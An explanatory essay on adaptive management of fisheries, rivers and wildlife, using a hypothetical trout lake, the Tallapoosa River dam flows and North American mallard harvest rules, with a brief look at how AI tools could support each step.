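# Adaptive management of natural resources and the place of AI decision tools in it

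## What adaptive management is and where it came from

Adaptive management is repeated decision-making in which managers also use their actions to reduce uncertainty about the system they manage. People apply it to fisheries, rivers, forests, wildlife and habitats, where managers have to make decisions such as this year's catch limit or a dam's water release even when nobody knows how the fish or the river will respond. The manager writes down the expected result of each possible action, takes one, measures the result, compares it with the prediction, and uses the comparison to inform the next decision. Ecologists and fisheries scientists developed the method in the 1970s and US government agencies later adopted it, but many programmes called adaptive management never complete the cycle.

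### One turn of the cycle

Each spring, the managers of a hypothetical lake with about 10,000 adult trout choose among three options: close the lake, allow a catch of 1,000, or allow a catch of 4,000. They want as many trout caught as possible over the coming decades without the stock collapsing. An objective function is a formula that scores outcomes by how well they meet that aim. The state is the measured condition of the system when the managers decide, which here is the number of trout found in the spring survey.

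During planning, the angling club and the biologists find that they disagree about what limits the trout. The club thinks food is the limit. In its view, half of the adults left in autumn survive the winter, and 5,000 young fish join them in spring however many parents there were. The biologists think the number of parents is the limit, so every nine adults left in the lake become ten by the next spring, up to the 10,000 that the lake can hold. Each view is a system model, a set of equations that predicts how the resource responds to an option. If the club is right, the lake can yield 4,000 trout a year indefinitely, with the spring stock settling at about 6,000. If the biologists are right, it can yield about 1,000 a year, and a catch limit of 4,000 would empty it in the third season.

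The managers start from the club's view and adopt a policy, which is a rule for choosing an option in each state. Their policy is to allow a catch of 4,000 whenever the survey finds at least 6,000 trout, and otherwise to close the lake. The lake has 10,000 trout, so they allow 4,000. Before the season opens, they also write down what each model predicts for next spring, which is 8,000 trout on the club's model and about 6,700 on the biologists'.

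The managers then monitor the lake. The spring survey, which is usually accurate to within 500 fish, finds 7,000. They evaluate the result by comparing it with both predictions. Both models had predicted a fall, so the fall alone doesn't distinguish between them, but its size favours the biologists' model. Then the managers adjust. The old policy would allow a catch of another 4,000, which on the biologists' model would leave about 3,300 trout a year later. They close the lake instead and write down two new predictions (about 7,800 and 8,500) to test against the next survey.

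Many fixed policies lower a catch limit when the count goes down, but doing so is not enough to make them adaptive management. Williams and Brown (2013), in *Adaptive Management*, call this conventional state-specific management, in which managers track the state of the system with new data but keep treating one model of the system as true. The lake's managers instead changed the policy itself because a prediction had failed.

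### Trial and error, monitoring and fixed plans

If the managers had skipped the predictions and closed the lake out of caution when the count dropped from 10,000 to 7,000, they would have made the same decision that spring but learned nothing about what limits the trout. This approach is called trial and error. Williams and Brown (2012), in *Adaptive Management*, an applications guide for the US Department of the Interior, object that it gives managers no systematic way to use a failure in choosing the next option, and no clear way to apply the lesson from one site to another. They grant that it sometimes improves management, but only slowly and at a cost.

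Monitoring alone also falls short, because its results may not affect decisions. A lake authority could count trout for thirty years while the council set the catch limit by habit. In *Adaptive Management*, the Interior Department's technical guide, Williams, Szaro and Shapiro (2009) observe that agencies monitor many resources but usually do not use the data systematically to improve decisions.

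A fixed plan with a periodic review looks closer to adaptive management because someone eventually checks the results, but the review can come too late. If the biologists are right, a ten-year plan to harvest 4,000 trout a year would empty the lake about seven years before the review. Even a timely review is of little use if nobody wrote down what the plan should achieve or which option to try next if it fails.

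### From British Columbia to the Interior Department

An early form of the idea appeared in fisheries science. Williams and Brown quote Beverton and Holt, who wrote in 1957 that the changes regulations produce in a fishery can supply the information researchers lack. The name and the method came from the University of British Columbia, where the ecologist C. S. Holling and the fisheries scientist Carl Walters began in the late 1960s to build simulation models quickly with the scientists, managers and policy people who would use them. They worked through dozens of cases, from Pacific salmon to ski development in the Austrian Alps. In *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources*, Walters (1986) recalled that they kept meeting the same obstacle. The processes that mattered most for prediction, such as the long-distance spread of insect pests, had effects that were clear only over large areas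 or long periods, and few scientists build careers on such studies.

Holling came to adaptive management through a theory of resilience, the ability of an ecosystem to absorb a shock, reorganise and keep its basic structure. In *Adaptive Management, a Personal History* (Holling and Sundstrom, 2015), he recalls that the word "adaptive" came to him on a flight over Managua. He had been reading about how survivors of the earthquake there relied on their extended families when the city's formal facilities failed.

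The book that followed, Holling (1978), *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*, grew out of a 1974 workshop and a two-year project supported by the United Nations Environment Programme. It criticised the practice of designing a dam or a pipeline first and reviewing the environmental effects afterwards. Holling opened with twelve "myths" of that practice, among them the belief that a development programme is a fixed set of actions that will need no revision. He was more favourable to trial and error than the later official guides. He argued that people have always met the unknown that way, and that it works as long as the error does not destroy the experimenter, the damage is reversible and the experimenter is willing to start again. Large modern projects break those conditions, partly because of their scale and partly because money and prestige make retreat hard. Holling wanted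 policies that would let trial and error work again. He differed from the guides largely in wording, since he too insisted on models and monitoring.

Walters brought in a second line of thought, from control engineering. Walters (1975), in *Adaptive Control Problems in Renewable Resource Development*, imagined the manager of a new fishery in a small rowing boat on the open ocean, watching the first vessel of a future fleet and unable to see beneath the waves. Walters and Hilborn (1975), in *Adaptive Control of Fishing Systems*, pointed out that a manager who always takes the harvest that looks best on current estimates may hold the stock at a suboptimal level that yields none of the data needed to find the best one.

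Walters's 1986 book turned this into a general argument for treating management itself as the experiment. His leading example is the sockeye salmon of the Fraser River in British Columbia, whose offspring return to the fishery four years after the parents spawn. In the records from 1939 to 1973, returns rise roughly in proportion to spawners, which suggests that the fishery had been leaving too few fish to breed, but the records don't show how many more it should leave. Walters drew two curves through the same points. On one, returns keep rising with more spawners but gradually level off. On the other, they peak and then decline. The curves give nearly the same return from one million spawners (4.4 and 4.6 million fish) but different returns from three million (7.0 and 5.7 million). Managers can tell which curve is right only by letting more fish spawn, and even that takes many years, because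 the variation he assumed between years (roughly 30 per cent) is larger than the difference between the curves.

Some biologists opposed the experiment when Walters and Hilborn proposed it. They argued that fishermen would immediately lose catch and perhaps also lose faith in the managers, and that basic research could answer the question without disturbing the fishery. Walters took the concern about fishermen seriously. He rejected the argument about research because an effect such as disease on crowded spawning grounds may not appear until the population is large, so small local studies could miss it no matter how long they ran.

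Two decades later, in 2007, the Interior Department published the first edition of its technical guide to adaptive management. The guide includes nine questions for deciding whether the approach suits a problem, and a "no" to any of them points to some other approach. The managers must face a real decision, be able to involve the people with a stake in it, and be able to state their objectives explicitly. They must be unsure what their actions will do, able to express that uncertainty in models, and able to design monitoring that informs the choice. They also need a way to measure progress, the freedom to change course, and a legal framework that permits all of this.

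The reasons behind the questions are mostly practical. A large dam is removed only once, so there is no next decision to improve, though the lesson may help with other dams in the same watershed. Forests can take decades to respond, whereas biologists can assess the effect of one year's duck-hunting rules in time to set the next year's. Learning must also be able to change the choice. If both models of the trout lake recommended the same catch, there would be no reason to pay for telling them apart. Managers also need influence over the outcome. Where they have little, Williams and colleagues suggest hedging or scenario planning, and where they have much influence and little doubt, they can simply compute the best strategy. The guide also warns that results are more likely to be slow and expensive than quick and cheap.

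### A decision problem or a way of working together

Williams and Brown describe two groups of specialists who have developed adaptive management more or less in parallel. One concentrates on models, measurement and optimal decisions, and the other on institutions, cooperation and the values of the people involved.

For the first group, adaptive management is a formal decision problem. The analyst specifies the states, the options, the system models and the objective function, and then computes the policy that scores best over time. In Walters and Hilborn's salmon problem the objective is to maximise

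Σ Cₜ e^(−δt),

where Cₜ is the catch in year t and δ is a discount rate that makes later catches count for less. The discount rate does real work here. With δ at zero, they point out, the calculation would put all its emphasis on better information for the distant future, whatever the loss of catch in the meantime. Their definition of the state is wider than a fish count. It also includes the current estimates of how productive the stock is and how uncertain those estimates are, so a harvest can score for what it reveals as well as for the fish it yields. (A manager who aims only at results and learns from whatever follows practises passive adaptive management; one who chooses options partly for what they will teach practises the active kind.)

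The collaborative tradition comes from Holling's workshops. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) summarized its 1978 book in *Expect the Unexpected* (1979), which sets out a model timetable. A core group of about four people and some fifteen specialists meet in February, April and September, do research in between, and build a computer model as they go. Participants include managers, experts and advocates for rival interests, and the project leader does not look for consensus at the start. About 30 trials had taken place by 1979, including a five-day workshop on Obergurgl, an Austrian mountain village where resort building threatened farmland and the environment. Holling and Sundstrom credit the models and alternative policies from such workshops with helping to suspend regional conflicts, in the Florida Everglades among other places. Holling is judging his own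 projects here, and he adds that implementation then failed in the Everglades.

The two groups differ over whether the main obstacle is usually uncertainty about how the system will respond or the difficulty of getting people to agree and act. Each group eventually needs the other. The best policy for the trout lake depends on whether the objective function includes the hotel owner's wish for a steady season, and that choice can't be settled by an algorithm. But a meeting can't establish whether the trout are limited by food or by the number of parent fish. Walters, whose book is full of mathematics, warned in its preface that some conflicts of interest are beyond any analysis. According to Williams and colleagues, the people involved may disagree about how the resource will respond, since monitoring can test that, but they have to agree on the objectives because adaptive management offers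 no method for settling disputes about them.

Williams and Brown combine the two traditions by putting one cycle inside another. In the inner cycle, managers decide, monitor the results and update the weight they give to each model of the system. In the outer cycle, they occasionally reconsider the objectives, the options and the set of models, which makes the process double-loop learning. Managers must revise their aims less often than their actions, or they can no longer tell which change produced which result.

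### Four kinds of uncertainty

Williams and Brown distinguish four sources of uncertainty, and the trout lake has all of them. Environmental variation is fluctuation in weather and other outside conditions, such as a cold spring that kills young fish. Partial control means that managers' decisions don't fully determine what happens. They set a limit of 4,000, but the anglers' catch may differ. Partial observation means that nobody sees the whole resource, so the survey can only estimate the stock. Structural uncertainty is not knowing which model of the system is right, here whether food or the number of parents limits the trout.

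These sources of doubt can produce the same count, which is the main difficulty in learning from management. The lake's managers read a count of 7,000 as evidence that the biologists were right. But the club's model also gives 7,000 if a cold spring cut the number of young fish from 5,000 to 4,000, or if the anglers quietly took 6,000 trout instead of 4,000. The stock may also have been 8,000, with an unusually large error in the survey. Managers cannot distinguish these explanations after one season, but they might after several if they record the catch and the spring temperatures.

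Adaptive management aims chiefly at structural uncertainty, because managers can reduce it by making repeated decisions and keeping good records. Williams and Brown expect learning to slow as the other three kinds of uncertainty (environmental variation, partial observability and partial controllability) grow. They think that past some point learning becomes too slow and costly to justify the effort, and they advise managers to assess this before they start.

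AI tools could help at nearly every step. In planning, language models (which are not system models) could search past studies and draft objectives, options or rival explanations for people to check. Reinforcement learning, in which a program finds a policy by trying actions, often in simulation, could help choose the action. Software that recognises animals in images or sound could do part of the monitoring, and forecasting programs could estimate the state of the system between surveys. At the evaluation and adjustment steps, language models could compare results with the written predictions and draft the case for changing the policy.

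## Planning: objectives, options and rival models

The trout lake example started with two system models, three options and one aim. In a real programme, people have to produce these first, which can be slow. On the Tallapoosa River in Alabama, about two years passed between the first workshop on objectives and the first change in how a dam released its water. Williams and colleagues call this preparation the set-up phase. By its end, a programme should have a group of participants, a statement of objectives, a list of options, a set of rival system models and a monitoring plan.

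### Separating values from facts

The group needs to include the people who can stop a decision and the people it will affect. Managers who leave them out may lose their support or face them in court. At Denali National Park in Alaska, where hikers can disturb nesting golden eagles, a few federal scientists and managers were enough, and the park superintendent makes the final decision. The Tallapoosa group had to include a power company, landowners, boaters, anglers, conservation groups and several levels of government.

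Such a group will disagree about facts, such as what limits the trout, and about values, such as whether the hotel owner's steady season matters more than the largest total catch. The two are easy to confuse in a meeting, because an angler who strongly opposes closing the lake has a motive to insist that the number of parent fish doesn't limit the trout.

Structured decision making is a procedure for separating facts from values. Irwin (2014), in *Adaptive Resource Management*, breaks a decision into the problem, the objectives, the alternatives (the options), the consequences and the trade-offs, in that order. People use values to choose objectives and weigh trade-offs, and facts to predict consequences. A hotel owner, for example, can then argue for a steady season without having a view on trout biology.

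A group can act before it settles a factual dispute, because each side can write its view down as a model. But it needs to settle disputes about values at the start, at least provisionally, so that it has an agreed way to score outcomes. Irwin treats adaptive management as a special case of structured decision making, suited to problems with clear objectives and uncertain science. When the objectives are unclear, the group needs conflict resolution first.

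The separation is never quite complete, because somebody has to decide which factual disputes are worth modeling. On Delaware Bay, where fishermen harvest the horseshoe crabs whose eggs feed migrating shorebirds, that decision was itself a compromise.

### From aims to an objective function

A group can't use an aim such as good fishing to score options until it decides what to measure. One aim on the Tallapoosa was to maximise angler satisfaction, so for *Angler Survey of the Regulated Reaches of the Tallapoosa River Fishery*, Lloyd and Irwin (2016) posted a questionnaire to 2,000 randomly selected fishing licence holders in the counties along the river. The group also has to distinguish what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else. Stocking a river is usually a means to better fishing, and an objective function that includes both may count the same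 benefit twice.

Irwin gives a worked example for the Gulf striped bass, a fish of southeastern rivers. It has seven measures, with weights that add up to 1:

- persistence of the population, 0.35
- natural recruitment (young fish joining the stock), 0.15
- hatchery fish released, 0.15
- prey, 0.125
- the combined catch of striped bass and its close relatives, 0.1
- trophy fish, 0.075
- cost, 0.05

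A table then gives the predicted value of every measure under each of 26 options. To score the options, one can rescale each measure so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, multiply by the weights and add up the results. The two options that increase stocking score highest, at about 0.80 and 0.79, compared with 0.33 for carrying on as before.

Someone who dislikes hatcheries might want to cut that weight from 0.15 to zero. The two stocking options would still come first, so the group needn't agree on the weight before choosing. The natural recruitment column is more worrying. Stocking raises its predicted value from 6 to 30, and if the measure counts hatchery fish as natural recruits, the stocking options score too high on it.

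A weighted sum lets a large enough gain on one measure make up for any loss on another. Some groups reject that trade-off and set a limit instead. At Denali the aim is to keep as many potential nest sites as possible open to hikers, provided that the number of territories with successful nests stays above its 20-year average. Managers of North American duck hunting use a method in between. They maximise the long-term harvest of mallards, but give less weight to a year's harvest if they expect it to leave the population below an agreed goal.

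### A short list of options

Duck hunting rules could combine opening dates, season lengths and daily bag limits in a great many ways. Since 1995 the managers have chosen each year from three packages (restrictive, moderate and liberal) or a closed season.

One reason for keeping the list of options short is computation. Dynamic programming, the standard way to find the best policy, works backwards from the value of future states and has to score every option in every state. With six fish species, each in one of ten abundance classes, there are a million possible states, and 30 options would mean 30 million scores at every step. A short list also helps with learning, because managers with a dozen annual decisions ahead of them can't try 30 options often enough to compare them.

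Options can come from a farmer, a programme on another river or a language model, but they must be feasible, acceptable to the group and different in their expected effects. Irwin notes that groups often get stuck when choosing options. People reject a measure that worked on a similar river because it can't work on theirs, or they find the options for a threatened species too severe or too expensive. The programme will then collect no evidence about the rejected options.

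### Rival models, and surveys that can separate them

Rival models are usually built to differ only in the relationship that people dispute, so any difference in their predictions comes from that relationship. At Denali the dispute is over how much hikers affect nesting eagles, and the three models assume no effect, a moderate effect and a substantial effect. For mallards, two relationships were in dispute, one between hunting and survival and the other between crowding and reproduction. Managers combined two versions of each to get four models.

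Williams and colleagues require that the models predict different responses to management, since otherwise management can't show which one is right. Whether they do can depend on the option. For the trout lake, starting from 10,000 fish, the models give these predictions for the next spring:

| Catch allowed | Club's model (food) | Biologists' model (parents) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
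| 1,000 | 9,500 | 10,000 | 500 |
| 4,000 | 8,000 | about 6,700 | about 1,300 |

Closing a full lake would not show which model is right. A catch of 1,000 would show little in one season, because the survey can be wrong by 500 fish. A survey accurate to within 200 fish would distinguish between the models even at the smaller catch, so it makes sense to plan the monitoring together with the options and models.

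Monitoring also has to rule out other explanations. Biologists at Denali visit each potential nest site up to three times in the breeding season before they record it as empty, because eagles are easy to miss. They count snowshoe hares as well, since a shortage of prey could be mistaken for an effect of hikers.

An otherwise sensible plan can fail if monitoring is slower than decision-making. At the Piedmont National Wildlife Refuge in Georgia, managers decide every year how much timber to cut to grow old pine forest for an endangered woodpecker. Their three models differ in how fast hardwood trees replace the pines. But the refuge's biologists survey only an eighth of the forest each year, so they can fully compare the predictions with the results only every eight years. Williams and colleagues suggest either surveying the whole forest less intensively every year or making decisions every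 eight years, though under the second option managers would also learn only every eight years.

### The Tallapoosa River

R. L. Harris Dam supplies electricity during peak demand. Before 2005 it typically released water in two pulses a day of four to six hours each, with almost no flow in between. The river below has 57 native fish species, five of which live in no other river system. Between pulses, parts of the riverbed dried out, and water temperature changed with every release. A US dam licence usually fixes one flow regime for its whole term, and the leaders of the Tallapoosa project wanted to show that an adaptive one was possible.

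They hired neutral facilitators, polled stakeholders and held an objective-setting workshop in spring 2003. The participants set up a board to govern the project and agreed on ten objectives. Many of these conflicted, chiefly because more power and a fuller reservoir meant less water for fish and boats downstream. Irwin and Kennedy (2009), in *Engaging stakeholders for adaptive management using structured decision analysis*, report that the modelling software was visual enough for participants to see how it represented their interests.

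The board had three things to decide: the daily flow pattern, the periods of steady flow for spawning, and the October flows for boating. For daily flow there were four options:

- no change
- a constant minimum that followed the natural flow at a gauge on an undammed stretch of the river
- the same minimum, but never less than 300 cubic feet per second
- the power company's own proposal, which was two pulses a day that kept the river at 75 per cent or more of the natural flow

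With four options for spawning and two for boating, that made 32 combinations.

The model behind the choice was a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables that gives the probability of each value a variable can take, given the variables that feed into it. One version, in Irwin's 2014 slides, has two rival hypotheses for each of six fish species: that the dam affects where the species occurs, and that it doesn't. The weight on a dam effect was 99 per cent for the stippled studfish but only 34 per cent for the Tallapoosa shiner. Riverbank erosion had equal odds of being high, moderate or low, so the network contained no information about which was more likely.

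In this version, the power company's proposal scored 260.1, the natural minimum 259.5, no change 256.6 and the 300-foot minimum 249.8. The top two were so close that a small change in anyone's weights could probably have reversed their order. The flow regime that the board negotiated as a starting point used pulses to raise the river's base flow, and included periods of steady flow for spawning in spring and summer and suitable flows for boating in October.

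The dam began operating this way in 2005, and researchers monitored the river every year until 2016. They stunned and netted fish at randomly chosen sites below the dam and on undammed stretches nearby, and fed the results into the network. Irwin (2019), in *Adaptive Management of Flows from R.L. Harris Dam (Tallapoosa River, Alabama)*, reports that some participants were not satisfied with how fish and invertebrates responded. It was still uncertain which flows would give the animals suitable water and temperatures, or give boaters enough days on the river.

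In *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions*, Chapman, Xu and colleagues (2023) write that the project reduced a river with many species, recreational users, dam revenue and seasonal temperatures to a formal problem with three states and four flow options. Their account leaves out the choices about spawning and boating, but most of the variables in Irwin's diagram do have only three grades, such as high, moderate and low. A population could shrink a good deal without leaving the moderate grade.

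Simplifying the model let people with opposed interests follow it and argue over it, and helped lead a private company to change how it ran its dam 13 years before the process of renewing its licence began. In making a case for reinforcement learning, Chapman and colleagues ask whether a model with more states and flows would have captured the trade-offs better, but they do not test this on the river. Such a model would also have had more quantities to estimate from the same dozen years of fish samples, and they list noisy observations and delayed effects among the project's difficulties.

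The list of options may have been the more serious limit. The turbines draw water from deep in the reservoir, which cools the river whenever the dam generates power (Irwin and Nichols 2014). The project's planners had named altered temperature as one of the main suspected causes of harm to fish, yet the options varied only how much water to release and when, not the depth it came from. If monitoring had shown that cold water was the problem, none of the options would have let the board fix it directly.

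The same issue came up again when Alabama Power applied for a new licence in November 2021. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) lists cold water, low oxygen and the erosion of private land among the main issues. In February 2025 river groups were still asking for better flows and for adaptive management, according to the Alabama Rivers Alliance's *ARA and SELC submit comments for the R.L. Harris Dam relicensing* (2025). FERC staff have since completed the final environmental impact statement.

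A flow experiment on the Bridge River in British Columbia went better, at least by its own team's account in *Resizing a River*. The team used structured decision making to design the experiment, and later to evaluate the results and refine the flows. They credit the approach with reducing biological uncertainty and preventing controversy. The total amount of water was fixed in advance, which presumably kept the most divisive question about values out of the discussion.

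### When to revise the frame

Objectives, options, models and monitoring plans reflect what people knew and wanted at the start. Revising them is the outer cycle of double-loop learning. In *Double-Loop Learning in Adaptive Management*, Williams and Brown (2018) look for evidence that could show when a change is due, and observe that managers often make such changes ad hoc.

Evidence that the list of options needs revision is fairly easy to find. Managers should revisit the list if two options have nearly the same predicted effects, if one has not been chosen after many rounds, or if a feasible option turns out to be missing. In a project in rural Australia to keep the parasite *Cryptosporidium* out of drinking water, farmers proposed new measures for the second round, such as keeping calves away from streams.

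If two models predict the same responses or lead to the same policy, managers need only one of them. A rapid and steady fall in a model's weight suggests that the model is wrong. Managers will find it harder to notice when every model is wrong, because weights only compare the models with one another. If a disease was killing the trout, and food and parents both had little to do with it, the less wrong of the two models would still gain weight. Managers therefore also have to check whether the best model's predictions come close to the counts. Williams and Brown describe a grassland project that kept failing to clear encroaching juniper with fire because its models had the wrong threshold for killing the trees. Researchers revised the models with data from fire physics, managers burned at higher intensity, and the restoration worked.

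Objectives change when people's preferences change or when a programme succeeds. Florida first managed its alligators to prevent a decline. As the population grew, so did complaints about nuisance alligators, and the aim became to keep numbers within 25 per cent of their 1980s level. Monitoring plans need revision when managers find that they are not measuring something important. The participants are the hardest element to assess. Williams and Brown cite tapering participation as a reason for review but give no formal measure of it. They also do not say how badly a set of models must fail before managers should replace it.

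The Tallapoosa project planned for such reviews. By 2012 its researchers had changed the fish sampling to allow for fish that are present but go undetected, and a review of objectives and options was due. Federal licensing law reopened the larger questions regardless, on a timetable unrelated to the evidence.

Frequent revision can hide which change produced which result. Suppose the trout lake's managers replace their spring survey with a sonar count that finds 20 per cent more fish. A lake with 6,700 trout on the old survey, as the biologists predicted, would now appear to have about 8,000, as the club predicted. If the managers also redefine the options that year, they can't use the earlier seasons to spot the mistake. Running both surveys for a few years would let them convert the old counts to the new scale and keep using them.

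## Learning from outcomes: how monitoring data update the models

The trout lake's managers judged by eye that a count of 7,000 favoured the biologists' model. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities when new evidence arrives, expresses that kind of judgement as a number. The US Fish and Wildlife Service used it for more than two decades to weigh four competing models of the mallard duck population. In that time the agency chose the same hunting season almost every year, which limited how much it could learn about the models.

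### Bayes' rule for model weights

Suppose model A predicts that next spring's survey will find 7.0 million ducks, and model B predicts 8.0 million. Both start with a model weight of 0.5. The survey finds 7.4 million.

To update the weights, an analyst works out how likely that count would be if each model were right. Counts never match even a correct prediction exactly, so the analyst needs a standard deviation, σ, for the size of a typical miss. If the misses follow a bell curve, the likelihood of counting y when a model predicted p is proportional to

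L = e^(−(y − p)² / 2σ²).

A model's new weight is its old weight times its likelihood, divided by the total of those products for all the models. For model A that is

new w(A) = w(A) L(A) / [w(A) L(A) + w(B) L(B)].

Model A missed by 0.4 million and model B by 0.6 million. If σ is 0.5 million, their likelihoods are 0.726 and 0.487, so the weights become 0.60 and 0.40. Other values of σ give quite different results from the same count:

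| Typical miss (σ) | L for A | L for B | New weight of A | New weight of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 million | 0.278 | 0.056 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 million | 0.726 | 0.487 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 million | 0.923 | 0.835 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

With σ at 1.0 million, one year's survey barely changes the weights. Each year's new weights are the next year's starting weights, so evidence accumulates. If A is right and the predictions stay a million apart, A's weight will typically pass 0.95 after two surveys when σ is 0.5 million, and after about six when σ is 1.0 million. Managers who make one decision a year would therefore reach that level of confidence about four years sooner with the more precise monitoring.

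A better survey can do only so much, because σ covers everything that makes a count differ from a correct model's prediction, including the weather. The standard error of the 2024 count of mid-continent mallards, the stock that breeds mostly on the northern prairies, was 0.25 million. If σ is 0.5 million, the other causes account for about 0.43 million, because the squares of the errors add. A perfect survey that found the same 7.4 million would have raised A's weight to only 0.63.

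Leaving out those other causes is worse, because it produces false confidence. The trout survey is usually accurate to within 500 fish, so σ is probably about 250. If survey error were the only source of variation, the count of 7,000 would raise the biologists' weight from 0.5 to more than 0.99. But if the weather also typically shifts the stock by 700 fish from one spring to the next, their weight rises only to about 0.7.

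### Counting ducks and choosing a season

The duck programme began in 1995 and depends on one of the largest wildlife surveys in the world. Each spring, federal, state and provincial crews survey the main breeding grounds of North America, more than two million square miles, mostly from the air. On the prairies, other crews count part of the same routes on the ground to correct for birds that the aircraft crews miss (Dooley, Rhodes and Zimpfer 2026, *Waterfowl Population Status, 2026*). The crews also count ponds, since ducks raise more young in wet years. The duck counts for the main survey area go back to 1955.

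Biologists measure hunting separately, by putting numbered bands on ducks before the season and having hunters report the bands of birds they shoot. Hunters don't report every band they find, so analysts need to know the reporting rate to calculate the harvest rate. If hunters report 80 out of 1,000 bands, they shot about 110 of the banded birds at a reporting rate of 73 per cent, but about 89 at a rate of 90 per cent. The Atlantic states had to correct the reporting rates for wood ducks and teal after new studies with reward bands. In the Harvest Management Working Group's *2022 Annual Meeting Report* (2022), their representatives expected the correction to lower the harvest rates and the estimate of how many birds the habitat can hold, but not to change the best option.

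The Service sets the outer limits of the season for each of four flyways, the broad north–south routes that ducks migrate along, and the states choose their seasons within those limits. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024), its report for the 2025 season, gives these options for the Mississippi Flyway, with the share of adult male mid-continent mallards that the Service expects hunters to take under each:

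| Option | Season | Daily limit | Expected harvest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | none | none | 0.9% |
| Restrictive | 30 days | 3 ducks, at most 2 mallards | 5.5% |
| Moderate | 45 days | 6 ducks, at most 4 mallards | 9.4% |
| Liberal | 60 days | 6 ducks, at most 4 mallards | 11.1% |

The rate for a closed season isn't zero because Canadians would still hunt. The packages have stayed much the same since 1997, except that the Service dropped a fourth, very restrictive one in 2003 because its expected harvest rate was hardly different from that of the restrictive one.

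Dynamic programming then gives a policy for every combination of mallards and ponds. For 2025, with 5 million ponds and a liberal season the year before, the Mississippi and Central Flyways get a liberal season at 5.25 million mallards or more, a moderate one at 5 million, a restrictive one between 4.25 and 4.75 million, and no season at 4 million or fewer. These thresholds fall as the number of ponds rises. Seasons in the Pacific Flyway depend on western mallards. Those in the Atlantic Flyway depended on eastern mallards until 2018, when the flyway switched to four other kinds of duck. The Service would prefer to optimise for all the stocks together but lacks the computing methods, though its preliminary analyses suggest that the loss from not doing so is small.

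Managers used to have each spring's count in time to set that autumn's season. They now decide a year ahead, under a procedure that followed a 2013 environmental impact statement. In October 2024 they used the spring 2024 count to choose the season for autumn 2025. The first count to show the effect of that season came in spring 2026, in time for the decision on the 2027 season. Simulations suggested that this delay would make little difference to the harvest. A final rule of August 2026 introduces a memorandum every three years, but the yearly harvest decisions continue.

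### Four models of the mallard

Hunters and biologists had argued for decades about whether hunting reduces duck numbers. On the additive view, which the biologist Jim Nichols described on the Ducks Unlimited Podcast (*RELOADED EP223*), every bird that dies in the hunting season means one fewer in spring. On the compensatory view, hunting deaths up to some level replace deaths from hunger, disease or predators, so about as many birds survive as would have without hunting.

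A second dispute was over how strongly crowding reduces reproduction. If reproduction is strongly density-dependent, the number of young per female falls steeply as the population grows, so a hunted population recovers quickly. If the dependence is weak, the remaining birds make up less of the loss. Hunting therefore needs the most caution when mortality is additive and density dependence is weak, and the least when mortality is compensatory and density dependence is strong.

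The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service based its four models on these two disputes and updated the models' weights by Bayes' rule after each survey. It expected these updates to eventually identify the model that best described the population.

Updating settled the dispute over density dependence fairly well, but not the one over hunting mortality. In the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2003), the two models with weak density dependence together had 91 per cent of the weight, and the two with additive mortality had 58 per cent. Both figures were the same in the Service's *AHM Report 2005* (2005). In its *2006 AHM report* (2006), weak density dependence still had 91 per cent and the evidence on hunting mortality was still equivocal. In the example above, a single survey raised model A's weight from 50 to 60 per cent. After a decade of updating, the Service had learned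 less than that about hunting mortality, the question hunters cared about most.

The models also changed. The Service added mallards from Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin in 1997, revised all the models in 2002 to correct a bias, and moved Alaska's birds to the western stock in 2008. The last change shows that redefining a stock can alter decisions even when the ducks themselves have not changed. In 2003 the Service had promised not to close the season while the stock was at 5.5 million or more. Subtracting an old count of Alaskan birds from that threshold gave 5.25 million, but simulations showed that this threshold would make closed seasons 70 per cent more frequent. The Service chose 4.75 million instead, which kept the policy's expected performance the same. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management 2012 Hunting Season* still used the four models.

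### From four models to one

In 2022 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service replaced the four weighted models with a single integrated population model, which fits several kinds of monitoring data together. The Service had used the old models to prepare for the 2022 season, so the new one first affected the 2023 season.

The model calculates next spring's mallard population by adding the adults that survive the year to the young that live until spring. Band recoveries supply the survival rates, the ages of the birds that hunters shoot help show how many young there were, and the spring counts provide a check on the total. The model also separates the true population from the counted one, which keeps survey error from appearing as a real change in numbers.

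The main gain is that it handles the old disputes by estimating how much hunting deaths lower survival. The Service updates this estimate and its margin of error every year. It can fall anywhere between fully compensatory and fully additive, which the four models didn't allow. The policy calculation then accounts for the remaining uncertainty. By the 2024 estimates, about 76 of every 100 adult males would survive a year without hunting. About 69 survive a year with a liberal season, in which hunters kill about 14, including birds they hit but don't recover. The effect of hunting on female survival is less certain.

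The estimates for reproduction are consistent with the old weights. An extra million mallards lowers the predicted number of young per female, but an extra million ponds raises it by about two and a half times that amount.

One advantage of the old arrangement was that a bad model's weight could visibly fall as a better model's rose. A single model has no relative weight to track, so managers have to watch its prediction errors. The Atlantic states did this with a similar model for eastern mallards. It predicted a stable or falling population for its first year of use, but the survey found 18 per cent more birds. The states' representatives also doubted the model's estimate that the survival of young birds had dropped by 16 to 18 per cent, because nobody could name a cause.

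The objective function changed at about the same time. Until then it had included the agreed population goal of 8.5 million mallards. The Service's stated objective is now only to maximise the long-term harvest. Patterson, in *Change To Federal Mallard Pop Goal and Impact on Seasons*, a thread on a duck hunters' forum, compared the tables for the 2022 and 2023 seasons and noticed that the goal was missing and liberal seasons now began at lower populations. Other hunters on the thread suspected the Service of changing the calculation to keep seasons liberal. Patterson thought the missing goal explained the lower thresholds. That is plausible, but the new model was introduced in the same cycle, so the two tables can't show how much each change contributed.

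A change of model can greatly affect harvest limits, as it did for pintails, a duck with its own harvest strategy. In the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management Hunting Season Report 2024*, a count of 2.22 million pintails led to a limit of one bird a day. A year later the count fell to 1.97 million, but the limit rose to three, mainly because the Service had adopted a new model and a new interim strategy.

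### The same choice every year

Mid-continent mallards fell from 11.9 million in 2016 to 6.2 million in 2023, and the best option didn't change. These are the figures behind the most recent seasons:

| Season | Survey | Mallards | Ponds | Option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | spring 2023 | 6.22 million (mid-continent) | 4.98 million | liberal |
| 2025 | spring 2024 | 6.61 million (mid-continent) | 5.16 million | liberal |
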